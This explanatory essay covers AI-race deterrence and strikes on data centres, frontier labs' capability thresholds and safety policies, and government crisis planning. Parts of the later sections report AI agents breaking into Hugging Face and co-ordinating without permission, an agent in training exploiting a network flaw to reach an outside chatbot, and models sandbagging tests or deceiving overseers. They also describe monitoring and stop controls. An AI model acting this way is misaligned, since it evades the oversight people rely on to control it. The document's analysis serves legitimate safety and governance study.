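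Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that nobody will put AI projects out of reach of sabotage, which means leaving data centres exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited their defences against missiles because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to last only until governments can verify each other's conduct and develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

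### Where deterrence becomes pre-emption

Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence because the threat should make the sabotage unnecessary. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that a threat can deter in two ways. Denial convinces the other side that its plan will fail, while punishment threatens it with harm even if the plan succeeds. Most steps on the ladder are denial, since sabotage would stop the project itself, but the top step is punishment.

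Either kind of threat works only if a state that holds back can expect to be safe. Let *r* be the chance that a state suffers sabotage if it races, *c* the chance if it holds back, and *S* the damage from sabotage. Racing then adds (*r* − *c*) × *S* to the damage a state can expect. If rivals can see clearly what is going on, *r* might be 0.9 and *c* 0.1, so racing adds 0.8 × *S*. If they mostly guess, *r* might be 0.6 and *c* 0.5, so racing adds only 0.1 × *S*. When *r* and *c* are equal, sabotage may still slow a rival down, but it gives the rival no reason to hold back, so it is pre-emption rather than deterrence.

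The proposal leaves room for this because a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) were more explicit, writing that MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM "represents AI preemption". They compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

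If both governments have declared that they will not tolerate fully automated AI research, and inspectors find thousands of AI systems doing it, a strike would carry out a threat that the other side could have avoided triggering. The case is different if an intelligence agency notices that a Chinese company has bought many chips and stopped publishing its research, and the United States attacks because superintelligence might be a few months away. Nobody has crossed a visible line. The attack is aimed at conditions from which a threat might form, so it is pre-emption in Anderson's sense. If the attackers used open force, lawyers would call it preventive war, as they did with Iraq.

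American policy analysts have begun to discuss the second case. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. The options include military strikes on data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. But he concedes in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the arrival of such AI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case any strike meant to come just before it would rest on a guess.

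Attacks of this kind can also produce the threat they were meant to stop, as Massumi would expect. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, because Iraq might one day have used it to make a bomb. Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. A country that lost a data centre to a pre-emptive strike might likewise continue its AI research in secret, and outsiders would fear that research more because they knew less about it.

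### Trigger, attacker and response

Nuclear deterrence depends on an observable trigger, a known attacker and a credible response. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch and show where it came from, and submarines that survive the attack can retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney checked MAIM against these and several other conditions and found that it did not clearly meet any of them.

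A developer can automate a little more of its AI research each month, so there is no event equivalent to a launch that shows a rival when to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible in the work of coding agents. Abecassis adds that developers cannot predict their own models' abilities well, so a foreign spy has little chance of doing better. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect.

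Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no enemy has taken down the power grid. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because everybody notices a blackout and the only uncertainty is how much damage would bring a response. With AI research, a rival may not know whether anything has happened.

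A rival with good intelligence would still make many mistaken attacks if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 5 projects in 100 are dangerous, and the rival attacks 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it would attack 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes.

Wildeford and Delaney worry that an attacker could use AI to imitate another country's hackers, leaving the victim unsure whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so nobody has to identify the saboteur. A developer who expects somebody to wreck the project has a reason not to start it. This argument works for deterrence by denial. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to warn a state that it has gone too far, which works only if the victim knows that another state caused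 the failure. Training runs often fail by accident, and if the victim blames faulty software, the sabotage delays the project without deterring anyone.

Critics argue that sabotage may not work and that the state threatening it may not dare to carry it out. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the AI war games Abecassis has seen, the two sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed development but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, point to a rival's weaknesses. The most advanced projects need enormous data centres that are hard to bury, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

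It is harder to say whether a state would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that China would risk nuclear war by attacking American data centres, and might rather risk American dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, although it was far stronger than China, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but they think this could change if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If states could see each other's AI projects more clearly, they would therefore be less likely to attack by mistake, but under more pressure to attack when the danger was real.

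Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that MAIM can deter only if the important decision-makers already know about it and believe in it. They expect any such regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state has to watch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful, since governments could deliberately improve their ability to monitor and disrupt each other's projects.

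### Incentives and escalation

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that the threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to give up its AI project. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or races and is sabotaged, so it loses little more by racing and might succeed. In the formula, *S* is small because sabotage mostly takes away something the state would have had to give up anyway.

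Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. It could push that state towards less dangerous methods than a recursion and make it spend money on protection instead of research. If the state refused inspections and fortified its data centres, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are reasonable, but they would slow a race and help rivals monitor it, whereas the original proposal promised that nobody would start one.

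Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers, thinks MAIM also misunderstands the Cold War. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia because there would be no clear sign of when to attack. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier called the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

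Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. States would have reasons to attack a rival's project even if nobody had written about MAIM, and the ladder and inspections should make such attacks less hasty. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor.

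This defence works for the inspections and clear communication, but less well for the advice to build up cyberweapons and leave data centres exposed, because both make a first strike easier. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they hide, disperse and strengthen their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience to limits on progress.

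The disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with AI advancing in some fields long before others, so that no country would gain complete power at a single moment. If that is right, MAIM risks war to prevent something unlikely. But if recursive AI development could produce a decisive lead within months, a well-protected data centre would let its owner reach superintelligence without interference.

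Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* roughly estimates how likely MAIM's prediction is to come true if the United States leads in AI. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, the paper gives a 60 per cent chance that it would resort to sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by six months, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The same estimates give about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) for an attack by China after which the United States does not back down, though this would not always lead to war.

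### Force to enforce an agreed ban

Abecassis proposes moving the line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could check this long before any system became dangerous, but drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits. A threat tied to such a line starts to resemble enforcing a compute cap.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal in *TIME* in 2023. He wanted governments to agree to a moratorium on frontier AI development and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted by Abecassis), even in a country outside the agreement. MAIM is meant to preserve a balance between rivals, who may go on developing AI, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems. It also differs from a pivotal act because governments would act openly,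 under a published rule.

The proposal caused an outcry, partly because some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted a nuclear attack. The article called for conventional strikes, but it also said that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, the book proposes that a coalition use "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" against rogue data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. The book's justification is that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". The reviewer thought such a regime would put the world on a permanent wartime footing, but also reported that the book warns readers against committing violence themselves.

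Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on what it achieves. Suppose it has a chance *w* of starting a nuclear war that kills a fraction *f* of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than *w* × *f*. If *w* is 10 per cent and *f* is one half, the threshold is 5 percentage points. For someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, striking a data centre about to produce it easily meets this test. But a cautious treaty sets its limit far below the level thought to be dangerous, so a typical illegal data centre might add much less than 5 points to the chance of extinction. Supporters could answer that the strike also protects the ban, because other countries would ignore a rule that nobody enforced.

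A public rule and a warning make such a strike less like pre-emption. The target knows the rule and can avoid a strike by following it, which keeps *c* low in the earlier formula. While the threat works, it is deterrence with a precautionary purpose, since it halts a named process before irreversible harm. The rule also lets inspectors check something they can establish, such as how many chips a building contains, instead of whether a project is about to become dangerous, which nobody can determine.

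Without the UN Security Council's approval, bombing a data centre in a country that never signed the treaty would be preventive war rather than law enforcement, however clearly the coalition had warned that country. Signatories have accepted the treaty's rule and perhaps its penalty, but treaties do not normally bind countries that have not signed them. The UN Charter allows force with the Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

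It also matters who decides whether a country has broken the rule. Iraq was subject to a public rule and received a final warning in 2002, but the United States and its allies invaded before UN inspectors had finished their work. If the states that would strike also judge the evidence, they can again act on suspicion rather than a visible violation. An independent inspectorate and a Security Council vote would reduce that danger for most countries. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Council could never authorise force against the two countries with the most advanced AI. Between those two countries, the ban would depend on the same kind of threat as MAIM.

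## Safeguards triggered by an AI system's capabilities

AI companies have also set thresholds for themselves, based on what a model can do instead of how many chips a building contains. They usually do this through an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company will put specified safeguards in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. Twelve companies had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against 65 criteria for managing risk.

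A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger than a limit on training compute is, but a company has to build the model before testing whether it crosses the threshold.

### Naming a danger and testing for it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI's ability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and the second of these is close to the "irreversible damage" of the Rio Declaration. OpenAI found that three areas met all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity,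 and AI that improves itself.

Each area has two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without people. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any model crossing a threshold.

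The company then tests its models with exam questions, simulated tasks and trials in which people attempt part of the dangerous work with the model's help. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Three companies' rules compared

The table compares the latest published versions of the three best-known policies. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its own.

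| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" in several areas of risk |
| Safeguards | Filters against misuse, security controls, monitoring, public reports on risk | Protection against misuse, theft and misaligned behaviour, stricter at each level | Security and release measures, with a documented safety case |
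| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| What would stop work | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations | A Critical ability for which OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | Broad release waits for an approved safety case |

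The most elaborate threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

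Anthropic's policy has changed most on whether to pause development. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

It now promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and to wait until its own protection is as good. Otherwise it would only "strongly consider" pausing.

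Neither situation is likely to arise often, because several companies are close together at the frontier and strong evidence about every rival's safeguards is hard to get. In a close race with some careless competitors, where the danger is probably greatest, Anthropic has not promised to delay. Its reasoning is consistent with the maximin argument, which gives no reason to prefer stopping alone. But if every company reasons this way, each will continue because the others do.

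OpenAI's stopping rule is plainer and requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it also decides when the halt ends.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is organised around AI abilities that could pose severe risks without further protection. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that before any broad release an internal body must approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomed the framework's stricter security standard but found the new governance section thin and thought the framework still relied on the company's own judgement.

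### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic made the best-documented decision under these rules on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. At that time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

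In one test described in Opus 4's system card, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points, so if both were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 / 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 / 12).

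Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It activated the ASL-3 protections anyway because it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations and block help with such weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

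The decision followed from an earlier rule change. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they couldn't, the model got the safeguards. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to do without the safeguards, as European law puts it on a company that wants to sell a new pesticide.

The rule was sensible for this kind of safeguard. As with the Iraq war, the comparison is between *p* × *L* and *C*, where *p* is now the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected harm from leaving such a model unprotected, and *C* the cost of protecting it. When *L* is 50 times *C*, effective safeguards are worth having at any *p* above 2 per cent, so a company should act long before it establishes that a model is dangerous.

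A mistaken suspicion would do less harm here than it did in Iraq. Anthropic could switch off an unnecessary classifier, though some biologists would have had harmless questions refused in the meantime. *C* is much larger for a halt to all development, so "we cannot rule it out" is a weaker reason for one.

Companies may not resolve doubt well on their own, because a company pays most of *C* while other people would suffer most of *L*. If the company counted only a tenth of *L*, it would protect the model only when *p* was above 20 per cent, rather than 2 per cent.

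### The higher biology threshold in 2026

The threshold that Anthropic feared Opus 4 had crossed now has a successor that covers known weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached this newer threshold, and the open question now concerns new weapons.

Under the current wording, a model crosses the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has in mind teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

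That doubt is reasonable, because this threshold is much harder to test than the one for novices. Researchers can test novices by recruiting beginners and scoring their plans against known methods. But there is no known method to compare with a plan for an unknown weapon, and researchers can't safely build the weapon to see whether it works. Any answer depends largely on experts' judgement of how useful a model's advice is.

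The policy also now requires less certainty that a model is below a threshold. Under the earlier rule, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough away from the threshold. Now it has to discuss in its regular Risk Reports whether it believes that it has crossed one. An evaluator who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed could honestly report a belief that it has not, but could hardly show that the model is far enough away. Anthropic may well have been much more certain than that about Mythos 5.2, but the wording no longer requires it to be.

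If a model crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic does not promise to meet that industry-wide standard on its own, and it does not plan a halt for this threshold.

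### A Critical model at OpenAI

OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt in August 2026 over Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. It tightened security around the model at once, stopped work that did not meet the new standard and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

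By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In tests by experts, it had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced this conclusion, along with the company's judgment that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Customers got the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), but only selected testers got its most advanced cyber abilities.

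The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, including large training runs. But the company announced that the model was Critical and, the same day, that its safeguards were adequate, so the formal rule requiring a halt never had to take effect by itself.

The published figures give some idea of what "sufficient" meant. In tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is why OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for suspicious accounts. OpenAI itself judged whether the combination was good enough for its own product.

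### Why "preparedness" is the wrong word

By the four sorting questions, most of these rules are precaution, even though OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework. A company acts after it has identified a danger in some detail but before anyone suffers the harm. It restrains its own work or adds protection to it, and it weighs the costs. Anthropic, for example, has to explain in each Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

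Preparedness in Anderson's sense has only a minor role in these safeguards. One measure for a Critical biological capability is to contribute to better pandemic preparedness, which would help after an outbreak regardless of its cause.

These rules justify continued development, which a moratorium forbids until somebody meets the conditions for resuming it. Under an if-then commitment, work continues until a model reaches a trigger, and usually continues afterwards with more protection. People who think current models are fairly safe can accept this because it places few demands on developers until there is evidence of danger. For people who think the next large training run might produce something uncontrollable, the test comes too late because the company must build the system first. Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

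### Tests that miss an ability

An if-then commitment is only as reliable as the test that triggers it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) describes how quickly such tests go out of date. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. This was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

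At that rate, a time horizon grows about 3.2-fold (2^(6/3.6)) in six months, the longest interval Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. The company also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must publish one within thirty days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

As models improve, evaluators also run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

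A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI requires evaluators either to find a way around this or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could do if it tried. This is a good approach when evaluators suspect sandbagging, but they would have no reason to suspect a model that hid its abilities well.

The general response to these problems is to apply safeguards when tests cannot rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This works well while the tests can still rule out danger in some models. If they can no longer do so for any new model, every model gets the safeguards and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. That is tolerable if the safeguards are filters and monitoring, but if the required response is a halt, the company must either stop for good or start trusting its own judgement over the tests. Anthropic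 has already moved some way towards judgement, since it says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Thresholds that companies can move

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its changelog makes it possible to see what moved:

- In October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own stopped triggering stricter safeguards automatically and became a reason for more testing.
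- On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard.
- In July 2026, it specified that the threshold for automated research does not count as crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. In 2025, for instance, it argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. The July change also makes some sense, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But it means that AI could produce most of a company's progress without crossing the threshold, if other sources of progress were declining.

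A company can reasonably revise its rules. The European Commission's 2000 guidance makes every precautionary measure provisional, and some of Anthropic's changes were stricter. One lets the trust that helps oversee the company demand an outside review. A revision should be judged by whether new evidence or an approaching model prompted it. The timing of the May 2025 revision looks bad, although the argument for it may be right. Outsiders would trust such revisions more readily if companies made them well before any model came near the threshold.

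### What the law makes binding

Governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. They must review the framework every year, explain any material change within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and it doesn't automatically require a halt when a system reaches a particular capability.

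Companies have also separated their legal duties from their wider promises. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. When OpenAI (2026) announced its own compliance document in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". A court might therefore treat OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level as outside the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. But the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have kept such a promise would risk breaking the law.

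The EU's AI Act is stricter. Developers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk as well as test for it, and face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The code of practice for such models is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and to continue developing or selling a model only if it meets them. This is the closest current law comes to a binding if-then commitment, although each company proposes its own criteria.

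Both sets of rules suit released models better than unreleased ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May, applies its assessments to models released outside the company. It assesses internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

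OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on capabilities. A national law with common thresholds would weaken Anthropic's reason for refusing to stop alone, because its American competitors would face the same rule.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A company cannot set a threshold for a danger it has not thought of, and OpenAI's criteria also exclude dangers it cannot yet measure. In 2025 it put several of these dangers on a separate list for research, including long periods of autonomous action and models that deceive their overseers or undermine safeguards.

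The break-in of July 2026 involved behaviour of this kind. OpenAI had thresholds for how much damage a model could do in cyberspace, but none for agents that co-ordinated with one another without permission. The company had focused its monitoring on internal use and large training runs, which it thought riskiest, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

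The approach OpenAI described in November relies less on naming specific capabilities. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A change in who can use the model and what it can reach therefore triggers the review, even if the model has crossed no capability threshold.

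The safeguards differ by stage. During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot rely on the model to behave well, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests whether the model gets around restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. After release, OpenAI also investigates patterns of misuse across accounts.

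Safety cases are meant to support these decisions. In an ordinary capability test, evaluators look for a particular danger, and a model passes if they don't find it. In a safety case, the developer has to argue from evidence that the whole system is safe enough, including the model, its surroundings and the people monitoring it. Anthropic's 2024 rule also required a positive case, but only about one ability, while a safety case covers far more. A safety case can still miss a danger that its writers don't think of. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

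Outside reviewers might notice what a company's staff have missed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Frontier Risk, Google DeepMind's framework provides for only limited accountability to outsiders.

When reviewers also miss a danger, OpenAI relies on noticing odd behaviour and stopping it. On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It has also made the stop automatic when monitors detect that a model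 has reached the internet. If a model does something else that nobody anticipated, a person still has to decide that something is wrong before ordering a stop, and that decision took much longer than 35 seconds in September.

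## Emergency planning and resilience against AI disasters

A company can cut off a misbehaving model while it runs on the company's own computers. Once AI agents have broken into another organization's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, people outside the company have to deal with the consequences. Preparedness for AI disasters is mainly the work of people in governments, hospitals, utilities and software firms who didn't build the AI but would have to keep essential services running after it had done harm.

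### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then plan for the highest-ranked ones. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "predict-then-act" and argues that it suits AI badly.

Britain's pandemic planning shows how a correct prediction can still lead to a bad plan. A flu pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease, such as COVID-19, that people without symptoms could spread. AI is harder to predict than flu, since experts' estimates of when it will reach various abilities differ by orders of magnitude. The British assessment requires a likelihood for each risk and leaves out new risks more than two years away. It treats AI as a long-term influence on other dangers, so it does not cover a sudden AI disaster whose probability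 nobody can estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues borrow an alternative from defence, capability-based planning, which starts from what a government would need to be able to do. "Capability" here means something a government can do, whereas in the companies' capability thresholds it means something an AI system can do. "Capacity" is a less confusing word for the first meaning.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the machines down. If it couldn't, they have found a gap in the law that they can close before anything happens.

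### From scenarios to capacities

The method begins with a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber disasters involving AI. For each kind, they picked three features, each with two possible values. For cyber disasters, the features are whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people have the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. This gives eight combinations for each kind of crisis, and they looked for a scenario to fit each one, taking the most severe if several did.

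Varied scenarios are useful in emergency planning because a list dominated by one kind of disaster produces plans skewed toward it. Twelve of the US Department of Homeland Security's fifteen disaster scenarios concerned terrorism, and the list of capacities drawn from them was also skewed toward terrorism.

Next, the researchers described each capacity as an action paired with a target. Pairing "contain" with "deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. They listed 65 of these pairs and devised five ratings for how each would perform in each scenario:

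| Rating | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capacity? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would its use do? | 1 to 3 |

A government can then set priorities using a rule that doesn't require probabilities. One such rule, "no-regret", gives a capacity a point for each scenario in which it is applicable, rates at least 2 for effectiveness and rates no more than 2 for externalities. Another, for a government that cares mainly about the worst cases, counts only existential scenarios and only capacities that have no substitute.

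The choice of scenarios still involves assumptions about the future, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. When every scenario counts equally, a planner who adds three more about cyberattacks makes cyber defence look more valuable. The researchers also compared their scenarios with five possible worlds of 2030 that the British government published in June 2026. Every scenario fitted at least two of these worlds, but most were closer to the one called "Take-off" than to "Slow Burn". The results therefore suit a government that expects fast AI progress better than one that doesn't.

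### What the pilot found missing

So far the researchers have rated only 13 of the 65 capacities, each at most twice, across 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). They did the rating themselves and offer the results as illustrations.

They judged that a government would generally have to prepare twelve of the thirteen capacities in advance. They put the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological crises and 36 per cent for cyber crises. The difference makes sense because many countries already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, while few officials have practised regaining control of an AI system.

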